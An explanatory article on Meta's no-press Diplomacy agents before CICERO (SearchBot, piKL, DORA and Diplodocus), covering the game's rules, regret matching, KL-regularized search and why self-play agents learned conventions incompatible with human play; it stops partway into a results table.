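# Meta's no-press Diplomacy agents before CICERO: SearchBot, DORA, piKL and Diplodocus

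## The game, its scoring and the idea of equilibrium

Diplomacy is a seven-player strategy board game that Allan Calhamer designed in the 1950s and first sold in 1959. Each player commands one of the great powers of Europe just before the First World War: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The game uses no dice. Before every turn the players bargain, often in private and with no duty to keep their word, and then they all reveal their written orders simultaneously. Players call these messages "press". No-press Diplomacy leaves out the bargaining, so players can signal to one another only through their moves.

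Between 2020 and 2022, researchers at Meta (called Facebook when they began) built three agents for no-press Diplomacy, in which players cannot send messages. These were SearchBot, DORA and Diplodocus. The researchers also developed a search algorithm, piKL. This work preceded CICERO, Meta's agent for the full game with messages. Programs had by then reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by practising only against themselves, but a Diplomacy agent trained the same way played poorly when the other players behaved like humans. The explanation depends on the rules of Diplomacy and on a mathematical guarantee that holds for two players but not for seven.

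### Orders and supports

The board divides Europe into 75 provinces, 34 of which contain a supply centre. A power may keep one unit, an army or a fleet, for each centre it owns. Russia starts with four centres and every other power with three. The first power to own 18, a majority, wins outright. On each turn a player gives every unit one order: hold its province, move to a neighbouring one, support another unit, or (for fleets at sea) convoy an army across the water.

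A province can hold only one unit, and all units are equally strong. Under Renegade Game Studios' *Quick Start Rules*, a unit counts as one, each support adds one, and the unit with the higher total takes the province. If the totals are equal, the attackers "bounce" and stay where they were.

*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, DeepMind, 2020) illustrates much of the game with one example. France orders its army in Paris to Burgundy. If Germany orders its army in Munich there on the same turn, the two armies bounce and stay where they are. If France's army in Marseilles supports the move, France wins two against one. But if an Italian army in Piedmont attacks Marseilles, the attack cuts the support, and the armies from Paris and Munich still bounce. Germany therefore needs Italy's help on the right turn to keep France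 out of Burgundy, and in the no-press game the two can't communicate to arrange it.

Support for a move works only if the support order matches the other unit's move exactly. In an example from Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), an army in Bohemia supports the army in Munich into Silesia, but the army in Munich heads for Tyrolia instead, so the support has no effect. A unit that stays put is easier to support because the order only has to name its province. Players may support anyone's units, and the owner cannot refuse.

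People also find it hard to coordinate without talking. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) counted how often players in a large collection of human games supported another power's unit, and how often that support was effective, meaning that the attack or defence would have failed without it. These supports were effective 23.6% of the time in games with private messages and 7.7% of the time in games without, although players gave about the same share of their supports to other powers in both (14.4% and 14.7%). Some of the ineffective supports may have been signals, because no-press players propose alliances by supporting a neighbour. Some players also propose a draw by ordering a convoy to Switzerland, which no unit can enter.

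They need these signals because a power with three or four units, facing six rivals of similar size, can rarely force its way into a defended province without another power's support, or at least a neighbour that doesn't interfere. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), who introduced SearchBot in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, call cooperation "almost essential" to victory, even though only one player can win. When one power nears 18 centres, the others tend to stop helping and combine against it, and about 60% of the games in Paquette and colleagues' collection ended in draws.

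### Too many actions to list

In these papers, an action is the set of orders that a player gives to all its units on one turn. A unit has about 26 valid orders on average, so a player with three units has about 17,600 (26³) possible actions, while a chess player chooses among fewer than a hundred moves. Ten units allow more than a hundred trillion actions, and seventeen, the most a player can have without winning, allow about 10²⁴.

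No program can score every action, so it needs a way to choose a short list. Random sampling works badly. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) points out that a support often has no effect except in a precise combination with other orders, so a good action can look useless until its last order is in place. Orders are also simultaneous, and a predictable player is easy to counter, so good play usually means choosing at random among several actions, with well-chosen probabilities.

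### Scores and the one-versus-six test

A solo winner takes the whole score. For draws, the Meta researchers mostly used the sum-of-squares score, which divides a player's squared number of supply centres by the sum of all players' squares:

score of player i = Cᵢ² / (C₁² + C₂² + … + C₇²)

Suppose three survivors draw with 12, 12 and 10 centres. The squares are 144, 144 and 100, which total 388, so the players score 37.1%, 37.1% and 25.8%. Draw-size scoring, the other common system, would give each of them a third. Squaring favours the leader. A player with 16 centres facing three rivals with 6 each holds 47% of the centres but gets 70% of the score. Since the seven players' scores always add up to 100%, the average is one seventh, or 14.3%.

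That figure is the baseline for the one-versus-six test, the usual way to compare two agents. One copy of agent A plays many games against six copies of agent B. If A plays as well as B in this setting, its average score is 14.3%. Researchers then swap the roles, because the six copies determine what normal play looks like, and an agent that plays well with copies of itself may do badly when the other six players are all a different agent.

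### Best response, equilibrium and what self-play guarantees

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to every action in every position. A best response is a policy that scores highest against fixed policies of the other players, but it can do very badly against different ones. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper is the best response to an opponent who always plays rock, but it loses every round to an opponent who always plays scissors.

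A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing policy alone. An agent's exploitability, which measures how far it falls short of equilibrium, is how much a player could gain by playing a best response to six copies of the agent, averaged over the seven powers. If a best response would average 40% against those copies, the agent's exploitability is 40 minus 14.3, or 25.7 percentage points. Diplomacy is too large for anyone to compute an exact best response, so researchers train an opponent to exploit the agent, and the opponent's gain gives a lower bound on exploitability.

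Self-play means training an agent on games against copies of itself. In two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, sound self-play algorithms converge to an equilibrium. In a balanced game, one that favours neither side, a player who follows an equilibrium policy does not lose on average against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the equilibrium policy is to choose each move at random a third of the time. The agent therefore doesn't need to know how humans play. Equilibria in these games are also interchangeable, so if two players have each worked out a different one, their policies still form an equilibrium when played against each other.

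With more players, neither property holds. Diplomacy is zero-sum in the sense that the total score is fixed, but any two players can gain together at the expense of the other five. An equilibrium policy is a best response only if the other six players follow the same equilibrium. If they play something else, even something sensible, the policy may do badly.

For example, an English fleet might hold Belgium with no support while France has an army in Burgundy and Germany has one in the Ruhr. France and Germany would both rather see either army in Belgium than the English fleet. Either army can force the fleet out if the other supports its attack, so France attacking with German support and Germany attacking with French support are both equilibria for the turn. But if both armies attack, each has a strength of one and neither gets in, and if both support, neither attacks. France and Germany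 therefore need a convention, a shared expectation about which workable way to cooperate they will use.

Agents trained through self-play develop shared conventions because all the copies learn together, but there is no reason to expect those conventions to match human ones. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, the Diplodocus paper, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) argue that even infinite computing power would not solve this problem. Their clearest example is that agents that learned to talk only among themselves would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

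### Regret matching

SearchBot and DORA both look for an equilibrium with regret matching, an iterative method that plays actions in proportion to how much better they would have done so far. For each action a, the method keeps a running total R(a), the regret, which starts at zero. On every iteration each player draws an action from its current policy π. The method then works out the payoff v(a) that each of a player's actions would have earned against what the others drew, and updates:

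new R(a) = old R(a) + v(a) − the average payoff of the current policy

π(a) = max(0, R(a)) / the sum of max(0, R(b)) over all actions b

If no regret is positive, the player chooses uniformly.

Suppose a player has three actions and a uniform policy. Against the actions the other players draw first, the three actions would have had payoffs of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.15, so the policy's average payoff is 0.20. The regrets become +0.10, −0.05 and −0.05. Only the first action has positive regret, so the player now chooses it with certainty. On the next iteration the other players draw different actions, and the payoffs are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.10. The policy's payoff is 0.10 because it always chooses the first action, so the second action's regret rises by 0.20 and the other two regrets don't change. The regrets are now 0.10, 0.15 and −0.05. Dividing each positive regret by their total of 0.25 gives a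 new policy of 40%, 60% and 0%.

Sampling actions keeps the computation small. With seven players and 20 actions each, an iteration considers 140 individual actions instead of the 1.28 billion combinations the full calculation would require.

In two-player zero-sum games, the average policy over all iterations converges to a Nash equilibrium. The general guarantee for seven players is weaker: their joint behaviour approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player could gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. Only experiments can show whether this produces good Diplomacy play.

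### Learning from human games: DipNet

Regret matching needs a short list of plausible actions and a payoff for each combination of them. Human games can supply both. An imitation policy is a neural network trained to predict human moves. Later ones were modeled on Paquette and colleagues' DipNet, which learned from a collection of 156,468 online games. About 33,000 of these were no-press. Players could exchange messages in most of the others, but the collection doesn't include the messages.

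DipNet takes as input the board position and the orders from the previous movement phase, which show who has been helping or attacking whom. A graph network, which passes information between neighbouring provinces, turns this input into a description of each province. A second network then generates legal orders one unit at a time, basing each on the orders before it. This lets DipNet propose a coordinated action without listing every possible combination of orders.

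DipNet predicted a unit's order correctly 61.3% of the time when given the player's true orders for the preceding units, and it predicted a player's complete set of orders correctly 23.5% of the time. People in the same position often play differently, which limits the accuracy of such predictions. DipNet was easily the strongest no-press program of its day. Playing against six copies of Albert, the best of the older hand-written bots, it won 28.9% of its games outright, while a single Albert won 5.8% against six copies of DipNet.

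In games that demand planning, however, imitation policies are much weaker than the experts they copy, as Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) note in the piKL paper, *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*.

Paquette and colleagues tried to improve DipNet by training it further through self-play. On their rating scale, the retrained version was level with the original. It did better in one-versus-six games that Gray and colleagues ran later. One retrained copy scored 18.9% on average against six originals, while one original scored only 6.7% against six retrained copies. However, the retrained version cooperated less effectively. In games between identical agents, the share of supports given to other powers' units rose from 7.4% to 9.1%, but the share of those supports that were effective fell from 10.2% to 5.3%.

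Payoffs come from a value network, a neural network that predicts each player's final score from a board position. This lets a program evaluate an action without playing the game to its end. Gray and colleagues trained their value network on human games to predict sum-of-squares scores.

An agent that tries to improve on human play while staying close to it also needs a way to measure how much the two differ. piKL and Diplodocus use the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For an agent's policy π and an imitation policy τ, it is the sum over all actions of π(a) × log(π(a)/τ(a)). It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows large when the agent often plays an action that humans almost never choose.

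## Searching one turn ahead: SearchBot and piKL

An imitation policy such as DipNet chooses actions that humans would probably choose, without calculating their consequences. SearchBot adds a one-step search. Each turn, it computes an approximate equilibrium for that turn only and uses neural networks to estimate later play. Its imitation policy and value network are trained entirely on human games, without self-play.

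### How SearchBot chooses its orders

Gray and colleagues trained the imitation policy on 46,148 games from the website webDiplomacy, using only the actions of players with above-average ratings. Paquette and colleagues had instead trained DipNet on players who finished with at least seven centres. That filter suits a policy that only has to play well, but search also requires predicting what losing players will do. Even without search, the new policy was better than DipNet, with an average score of 20.2% against six copies of it.

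On each turn, SearchBot goes through four steps:

1. The imitation policy lists its most probable actions for each of the seven players, usually five per unit. A player with three units gets a list of 15.
2. To score a combination of actions, one per player, the program works out the result of the turn and then lets the imitation policy play all seven sides for another two or three rounds of movement. The value network then scores the position they reach.
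3. Regret matching uses these scores as payoffs and adjusts all seven players' policies over 256 to 4,096 iterations.
4. SearchBot draws its action from its own part of the resulting equilibrium.

The search took about 20 minutes per turn in games where players had a day to move, and about two minutes in fast games, with settings that needed less computation. Playing out more than three or four rounds in step 2 brought no further improvement.

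SearchBot draws its action from the policy of the last iteration. The guarantees for regret matching apply to the average policy over all iterations, but that average can still include bad actions from early in the search. The last policy often puts nearly all its weight on one action. Opponents could exploit this if they could predict the action, but it depends on random numbers that they don't know. Gray and colleagues ran the search 1,024 times on each of two early turns and averaged the last policies. That average was a little over half as exploitable as the average policy from a single run.

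SearchBot can move far from human play, as one search of the opening turn shows. As Turkey, the imitation policy usually sends the army in Constantinople to Bulgaria and the army in Smyrna to Constantinople. It gave this action a probability of 62%, which the search cut to 3%. The search raised the probability of sending the Smyrna army to Armenia, on Russia's border, from 25% to 83%. The estimated scores of the two actions were only one percentage point apart, at 12.8% and 13.8%.

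### Results against other programs

Search made a large difference in one-versus-six games. The table gives the average score of one copy of the agent on the left against six copies of the agent at the top.

| One copy of | Six DipNets | Six imitation policies | Six BRBots | Six SearchBots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy | 20.2% | – | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| BRBot | 67.3% | 69.3% | – | 11.1% |
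| SearchBot | 51.1% | 52.7% | 17.2% | – |

Gray and colleagues also built BRBot, a simpler program, for comparison. It uses the same short lists but searches only over its own actions, playing a best response for the current turn on the assumption that the other six players follow the imitation policy. (A later agent of the same name, in the Diplodocus paper, is a trained network.) BRBot does better than SearchBot when the other players do follow that policy. Against six SearchBots, however, it scores below the 14.3% baseline, while one SearchBot against six BRBots scores above the baseline. Computing an equilibrium therefore gives somewhat lower scores than best response against predictable opponents, but higher scores against opponents who also search.

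SearchBot also averaged 69.3% in 25 games against six copies of Albert, the hand-written program that DipNet had already beaten.

### Results against people

Gray and colleagues entered SearchBot anonymously in 116 no-press games on webDiplomacy. Its average score was 26.6%, with a standard error of 3.2 points, and it won 16 games, drew 43 and lost 57. It ranked 17th of 901 no-press players under the site's rating system, which accounts for the strength of opponents. Most of the games used draw-size scoring, but SearchBot's value network predicts sum-of-squares scores. Under sum-of-squares scoring, its average would have been 30.9%.

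Gray and colleagues kept changing the agent during the three months of games, fixing serious bugs, improving the algorithm and updating the model. The 26.6% is therefore an average over several versions, and the final one may have been stronger.

Players in anonymous games have little chance to learn an opponent's habits, so Gray and colleagues invited two experts to test whether people could learn to exploit SearchBot. Doug Moore and Marvin Fried had finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention. In each game, one expert played against six copies of the same program, with 35 games per program, five as each power. The experts' average score was 39.1% against DipNet, 22.5% against the imitation policy and 5.7% against SearchBot. With each power, they played SearchBot last, after practicing against the other two programs.

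The 5.7% came entirely from the experts' five games as France, in which they averaged 40%. They scored nothing in the other 30. Five games are too few to establish a weakness, but the experts may have found one while playing France.

An opponent trained to exploit SearchBot would be a harsher test than a person, but SearchBot needs at least a minute per turn, which made such training too slow. Gray and colleagues instead trained a fast network, SearchBot-clone, to imitate SearchBot. An agent trained to exploit six copies of the clone scored at least 42%, compared with at least 54% for one trained against the imitation policy. The clone plays worse than SearchBot, so the researchers expect a similar opponent to score less than 42% against the original, though nobody measured how much less.

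SearchBot's clearest weakness was the endgame. When one power was about to win unless the others combined against it, SearchBot sometimes kept attacking the players it needed as allies. One cause was its short list of candidate actions, which covers a smaller share of the possible actions late in the game, when players have more units. Gray and colleagues confirmed that in some positions the list contained no action that could prevent the loss. They also suspected that the networks had been trained on too few late positions, and that a network given only the most recent orders as history can't predict well how other players will respond to an attack.

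Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion, reviewed seven of the games. He gave SearchBot ten out of ten for a win as England and two out of ten for a game as France. As France, it defended well for years, then kept attacking Germany while another power reached 18 centres. Goff summed up the French game as "good tactics but terrible game awareness and strategy". In a game as Austria, SearchBot missed the same winning combination four turns in a row.

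### Why the search worked without a guarantee

With seven players, regret matching guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium, and players who can't communicate have no way to correlate their actions. Even if each search came close to a Nash equilibrium, different players' searches might reach incompatible equilibria. For example, France and Germany might both attack Belgium, and neither would get in.

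Gray and colleagues checked whether this happened to SearchBot. In positions from 28 simulated games, they measured how much players could gain by switching to a best response from the current turn's short lists. Regret matching reduced this gain as it ran, while the imitation policy was only slightly less exploitable than a random choice from the list. They then averaged the policies from two independent searches of the same position. The average was about as exploitable as either policy alone. Averaging incompatible equilibria should have made it much more exploitable, so the searches had found compatible ones.

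Regret matching doesn't ensure this in general. In *Equilibrium Finding in Normal-Form Games Via Greedy Regret Minimization*, Zhang, Lerer and Brown (2022) note that such methods often come close to a Nash equilibrium in practice, even with more than two players. But in their randomly generated games with three or more players, exploitability no longer fell in step with regret. They also note that the methods can't be relied on to find a particular equilibrium.

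*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) proves a guarantee for self-play in some games with more than two players. It applies when a game nearly breaks down into two-player zero-sum games, one for each pair of players, and equilibria of the whole game are close to equilibria of each two-player game. The paper tests the idea on a small version of poker. Diplomacy looks like a poor fit, because the value of a French attack on an English fleet with German support depends on the orders of all three players.

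Human data is a more likely explanation. Every search of a position starts from the same short lists of moves, which leave out most of what humans would never play, and the imitation policy also plays out the turns that follow. This probably leaves few conventions on which the searches could differ. However, the compatibility test compared SearchBot only with itself. The evidence that its conventions also suit people is its score on webDiplomacy and a few moments in individual games. In one game that Goff reviewed, SearchBot, playing Russia, seemed to him to have successfully signalled an alliance with Turkey through its moves.

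### piKL: a penalty for departing from human play

SearchBot's short lists exclude actions that humans almost never choose, but nothing keeps the search close to human play within the lists. In the Turkish opening, an estimated gain of one percentage point was enough to make the most common human action rare. Jacob and colleagues found that search made an imitation policy much stronger but worse at predicting players' orders in 226 human no-press games. This can hurt the agent's play, because it uses the same search to predict the other six players. If the search predicts that they will abandon a common move for a tiny gain, the agent prepares for moves that humans won't make.

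piKL is a search algorithm that charges each player for departing from an anchor policy, the fixed imitation policy trained on human games. Each player's objective is:

expected score − λ × (KL divergence of the player's policy π from the anchor policy τ)

The weight λ (lambda) controls how strongly piKL penalizes departures from the anchor policy. At λ = 0 the penalty disappears and piKL becomes an ordinary equilibrium search. As λ grows, the players' policies approach the anchor. The penalty applies to all seven players, so the search looks for policies from which no player can gain by deviating once the penalty is included.

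To find them, piKL modifies hedge, an iterative method similar to regret matching. Hedge gives every action some probability, which rises exponentially with how well the action would have done so far. In the simplified notation that Bakhtin and colleagues use in the Diplodocus paper, each iteration of piKL sets:

π(a) proportional to exp[(Q(a) + λ log τ(a)) / (κ + λ)]

Here Q(a) is the average score that action a would have earned against the other players' actions so far, and κ is a number that shrinks towards zero as the search continues. Once κ is negligible, the rule becomes:

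π(a) proportional to τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

The search multiplies the human probability of each action by a factor that grows with the action's expected score, then rescales the results to add up to one. If one action scores λ more than another, the odds of choosing it over the other rise by a factor of about 2.7.

Suppose a player has three actions. Humans usually choose A and sometimes choose B, which is better than A. They almost never choose C, which has a slightly higher estimated score than B.

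| Action | Human probability τ | Expected score Q | piKL, λ = 0.1 | piKL, λ = 0.01 | piKL, λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.20 | 71% | 3% | 0% |
| B | 20% | 0.25 | 29% | 97% | 48% |
| C | 0.001% | 0.26 | 0.002% | 0.01% | 52% |

At λ = 0.1, the policy stays close to human play, and B's probability rises only from 20% to 29%. At λ = 0.01, the policy nearly always chooses B, the better of the two human actions. At λ = 0.001, C's advantage of one percentage point over B multiplies its odds relative to B by about 22,000, which outweighs humans choosing B 20,000 times as often. With no penalty, the player would always choose C. The example holds the expected scores fixed, but in a real search they change with the other players' policies.

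Jacob and colleagues also proved a limit on how far piKL can move from the anchor. After enough iterations, the KL divergence between a player's average policy and the anchor is at most the player's highest possible score divided by λ. This limit is loose at the values they used. Diplomacy scores run from 0 to 1, so at λ = 0.001 the limit is 1,000, while a policy that always chose C in the example would have a divergence of only about 11.5. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether piKL plays like a human at a given λ.

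### What piKL gained in Diplomacy

Jacob and colleagues kept SearchBot's one-step procedure but used newer networks and at most 30 actions per player. They trained the value network to predict what SearchBot's value network would estimate after several more phases of play, so the search no longer played out extra turns. They compared piKL with searches that used the same new networks but had no penalty. The table gives average scores over about 700 games per pairing.

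| Search method | One copy against six imitation policies | One imitation policy against six copies |
|---|---|---|
| piKL, λ = 0.1 | 21.1% | 8.3% |
| piKL, λ = 0.01 | 44.2% | 2.5% |
| piKL, λ = 0.001 | 52.7% | 1.8% |
| piKL, λ = 0.0001 | 49.7% | 2.1% |
| piKL, λ = 0.00001 | 46.9% | 1.6% |
| Hedge, no penalty | 46.5% | 1.5% |
| Regret matching, no penalty | 46.2% | 1.4% |

At λ = 0.1, piKL predicted the orders of both weak and strong human players about as accurately as the imitation policy did. Jacob and colleagues put its score at 1.4 times the imitation policy's. At λ = 0.001, it scored higher than the searches without a penalty and was about 6% more accurate. A small penalty therefore improved play against human-like opponents, plausibly because it makes the search's predictions of those opponents more realistic. It also discourages actions like C, whose small estimated advantage may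 be an error in the value network.

piKL's advantage was smaller against more varied opponents. Jacob and colleagues drew all seven players in each game at random from a pool of eight agents, including DipNet, SearchBot and BRBot. piKL with λ = 0.001 averaged 32.9% and regret matching with the same networks averaged 31.3%, each with a standard error of 0.7 points, so chance could account for the difference. At the other values of λ they tried, piKL did no better than regret matching. The new networks and search settings mattered far more in this pool than the choice between piKL and regret matching, since the original SearchBot averaged only 13.4%.

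In chess and Go, search that stayed close to an imitation policy predicted human moves better than the policy alone. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 54.3% for chess players rated 1900 to 1999 and from 57.8% to 58.5% for Go professionals. In Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues found no clear improvement in prediction over imitation, but search played more strongly at the same accuracy.

In these results, the λ that best predicted human play was 0.1, while the λ that scored best was 0.001. piKL could not use both, because it applies a single λ to its model of the other players and to its own play. Diplodocus later replaced the single value with a probability distribution over λ.

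## Why self-play failed among human-like players: DORA

SearchBot and piKL search during play, but their networks are trained on human games. An agent that trains by self-play can keep improving beyond what it could learn from those games, and it may not need them at all. Bakhtin and colleagues introduced DORA in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*. It was the first agent to learn seven-player no-press Diplomacy without human data. An agent trained with the same method beat top human players at a two-player version of the game. But in the full game, DORA scored below average against six copies of SearchBot.

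### Self-play before DORA

Paquette and colleagues retrained DipNet through self-play, rewarding it for the final result and for each supply centre it gained along the way. The retrained version cooperated less effectively. They compared this with results from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. Simple reinforcement learning methods had also failed to learn cooperation in that game.

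Even so, the retrained version did not score worse against the original. Bakhtin and colleagues write in the Diplodocus paper that it did, but the published scores don't support this. Anthony and colleagues measured 15.1% for one retrained copy against six originals, compared with 14.2% for an original in the same seat. Gray and colleagues' games favoured the retrained version more clearly.

Anthony and colleagues had more success with a different kind of self-play. They started with a policy trained to imitate humans and improved it in rounds. In each position, their program sampled some actions for a player, tried each one against sampled actions of the other six players, and chose the action with the best estimated result. They then trained new networks to predict these choices. In the strongest version, the other players' actions came from a randomly chosen earlier round, so the program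 learned to respond to its play from all earlier rounds, not just the latest. To keep some connection to human play, half of the actions it considered always came from the original imitation policy.

One copy of this agent scored 19.4% against six DipNets, while one DipNet scored 0.8% against six copies of the agent. When a game reached its time limit, the surviving powers shared the score equally. As training went on, the agent soon stopped improving against DipNet, which imitates human players, but kept improving against a mixture of other self-play agents. It also began to support other powers' attacks more often and help them hold their positions less often, and neighbouring powers spent less of the game at peace.

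### How DORA learns

DORA starts with untrained networks and, after a short warm-up on random legal orders, repeats four steps:

1. A proposal network suggests actions for every player. DORA samples 250 per player and keeps the 50 most probable.
2. Regret matching computes an approximate equilibrium over these actions in 256 iterations. The payoffs come from a value network, which scores the position after the turn.
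3. Each player draws an action from its equilibrium policy and the game moves on. One time in ten, a player instead chooses at random among its 50 actions, so that training covers more positions.
4. The proposal network learns to predict the equilibrium policies, and the value network learns to predict the equilibrium's expected score.

SearchBot also performs the first two steps, but its search never changes its networks. In DORA, each search produces training data for the networks that guide later searches. Bakhtin and colleagues call this loop deep Nash value iteration. Leaving aside a discount on later rewards, the value network's target for a position s is:

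target for V(s) = sum over all combinations of actions a of σ(a) × V(next position after a)

Here σ(a) is the probability that the players choose combination a in the equilibrium. Suppose the equilibrium leads to a position worth 0.30 to France with probability 70%, and to one worth 0.10 with probability 30%. The target is 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.24. If the network had estimated 0.20, training moves its estimate towards 0.24. At the end of a game the actual score replaces the estimate, so training passes information about results back from final positions to earlier ones.

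With seven players and 50 actions each, a turn has about 780 billion combinations, so DORA estimates the sum from a sample of them. In a two-player zero-sum game, an exact version of the loop that considers every legal action converges to a Nash equilibrium, but this isn't guaranteed with seven players.

### Finding the actions that the network misses

If the proposal network never suggests a good action, the search can't choose it and the network never learns it. Bakhtin and colleagues saw this happen in a game between an earlier version of the agent, playing France, and a human playing Austria. France had an army deep in enemy territory, in Tyrolia. Austria had more than four million valid actions, and only two of them would dislodge the army and stop it from escaping further east. Neither was among the actions the network proposed, so the agent treated the army as safe, though human players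 quickly saw the danger.

DORA looks for actions missing from the short list with a method called double oracle. It computes an equilibrium over the list, then searches outside the list for an action that would do better against that equilibrium. If it finds one, it adds the action and recomputes the equilibrium. The standard method checks every possible action, which is impossible in Diplomacy, and a random sample of 1,000 would almost never include either of Austria's two good replies.

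DORA instead makes small changes to actions that already look good. It takes one of the player's most probable actions, picks a random place on the map, and gives new random orders to the player's units next to it, leaving the rest of the action unchanged. This works because neighbouring units have the most need for coordinated orders, as when one attacks and another supports it. During training, DORA generates 1,000 such variants at a time and adds the best one if it raises the player's expected score by more than four percentage points.

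In tests on the two-player game, agents trained without double oracle reached an Elo rating of 927. Double oracle raised this to 956 when it tried random actions and to 1,023 when it changed neighbouring orders. The final agent found Austria's reply without extra search during play, because its proposal network had learned to suggest it.

### Two players: France against Austria

The two-player version keeps the full map and usual rules but leaves only France and Austria. Players don't need allies, but the game still has the enormous number of actions that makes Diplomacy hard to search. Five strong players from webDiplomacy, including the one ranked first at this version, played 26 official games against DORA after as many practice games as they liked. DORA averaged 87%. It won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side.

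With so few games, luck could have affected the result, so Bakhtin and colleagues also calculated a score that removes some of the luck. DORA chooses at random among several actions, and sometimes it picks the one that works best against the opponent's orders. Suppose it is equally likely to choose either of two actions, and the opponent's orders make one worth 0.7 and the other 0.3. The average is 0.5, so if DORA picks the better action, 0.2 of its value is luck. Subtracting these amounts over each game reduced DORA's average to 78%, still far above an even result.

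Although DORA was better than any human at this game, it was far from an equilibrium. Bakhtin and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit it, starting from DORA's own networks, and this opponent won 90.5% of its games. When DORA also used double oracle during play, the figure fell to 85.8%. Against an exact equilibrium policy, no opponent could average more than 50% across the two sides.

### Seven players

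For the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues trained DORA from scratch and a second agent, HumanDNVI-NPU (NPU stands for "no proposal update"), starting from networks trained on human games. During its training games, HumanDNVI-NPU always took its candidate actions from the human imitation policy. A separate proposal network learned from the results, but the agent used it only after training. The table gives the average score of one copy of the agent on the left against six copies of the agent at the top. DORA, HumanDNVI-NPU and SearchBot all used the same search settings.

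| One copy of | Six DipNets | Six SearchBots | Six DORAs | Six HumanDNVI-NPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

DORA scored above the 14.3% baseline against six DipNets, so it could beat a plain imitation of human play. But SearchBot and HumanDNVI-NPU scored about twice as high in the same test, and DORA fell below the baseline against six SearchBots. A single SearchBot did much worse against six DORAs, scoring 1.1%.

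Bakhtin and colleagues then trained DORA a second time, changing only the random seed. Each version did badly among copies of the other. One copy from the first run scored 7.5% against six from the second, and one from the second scored 3.2% against six from the first.

### When an attack and its support must match

Bakhtin and colleagues attribute these results to the need for different players' orders to match. Suppose German armies are holding in Belgium and the Ruhr. A French army in Burgundy can attack either province, and an English army in Holland can support either attack. The attack succeeds only if both choose the same province. In this simplified game, France and England each receive 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails.

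| | England supports an attack on Belgium | England supports an attack on the Ruhr |
|---|---|---|
| France attacks Belgium | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| France attacks the Ruhr | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both matching pairs are equilibria, since neither player can gain by changing its order alone. Choosing at random is also an equilibrium, but the attack then succeeds only half the time. If a French player who always attacks Belgium meets an English player who always supports attacks on the Ruhr, both get nothing, even though each is playing its part of an equilibrium.

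Regret matching shows how self-play might settle on one of these. Both players begin by choosing at random. If both draw Belgium first, each has a regret of +0.5 for Belgium and −0.5 for the Ruhr, so both choose Belgium from then on. If both draw the Ruhr, they settle on the Ruhr. If their draws differ, they keep adjusting until they settle by chance on the same province.

An agent that has learned either convention scores 1 when it plays with copies of itself, so its self-play results can't show which convention humans use. If 90% of human players in England's position would support an attack on Belgium, a French agent that learned to attack Belgium would succeed with them 90% of the time, while one that learned to attack the Ruhr would succeed 10% of the time.

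### The argument from incompatible equilibria

The case against relying on self-play alone has four premises:

1. Seven-player Diplomacy has many equilibria, with different conventions for cooperating.
2. A player who follows one equilibrium may do badly among players who follow another.
3. Humans use only a few of the possible conventions.
4. Self-play rewards an agent for agreeing with its copies, whichever convention they agree on.

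It follows that an agent trained only with its own copies will probably learn conventions that humans don't share, however long it trains.

The two DORA runs are the best evidence that different conventions exist and are incompatible. Each run's player scored far below 14.3% against six copies of the other, whereas a player that was simply better should have scored well. These scores show that the two policies are incompatible, but they don't show that either is an equilibrium. Even the two-player agent was far from equilibrium, and Bakhtin and colleagues did not train an opponent to exploit the seven-player one.

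There is less direct evidence about human conventions. Jacob and colleagues found that DORA correctly predicted only 29.1% of human orders, and HumanDNVI-NPU only 37.8%. As a rough comparison, DipNet predicted 61.3% on a different set of games. The self-play agents clearly played very differently from humans, but an agent can also differ because it has found better moves. HumanDNVI-NPU scored 36.3% against six SearchBots despite predicting human orders poorly. It may have kept the conventions that matter most for cooperation while changing much of the rest.

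The last premise applies to ordinary self-play, and researchers have tried to change the training so that agents avoid arbitrary conventions. In the Diplodocus paper, Bakhtin and colleagues report that such methods had worked to some extent in simplified settings, but by 2022 nobody had shown them to be competitive with humans in large cooperative games.

### Was DORA simply a weak player?

DORA might also have done badly because it had not learned the game well enough. Seven-player games last four to five times as long as two-player ones, and each equilibrium takes about three times as much computation. To save time, Bakhtin and colleagues used smaller networks and ran part of the training without double oracle. A related experiment suggests that better training would have helped. An agent trained from scratch without double oracle scored 3.5% against six SearchBots, and 8.0% after a further,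 much shorter period of training with double oracle.

Network size does not seem to be DORA's main problem. HumanDNVI-NPU used the same small network design, as did a retrained SearchBot that scored 48.1% against six DipNets, almost the same as the original. For the Diplodocus paper, Bakhtin and colleagues retrained DORA with the newer network design that Diplodocus uses. The retrained DORA averaged 13% both in a tournament with people and in a varied pool of agents built on human data, where the two versions of Diplodocus averaged 28% and 29%.

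More self-play did not always help. The next table shows how agents that began with networks trained on human games scored against six SearchBots as their training continued. Self-play also changed the proposals that HumanDNVI used during training, but not those that HumanDNVI-NPU used.

| Training updates | HumanDNVI-NPU | HumanDNVI |
|---|---|---|
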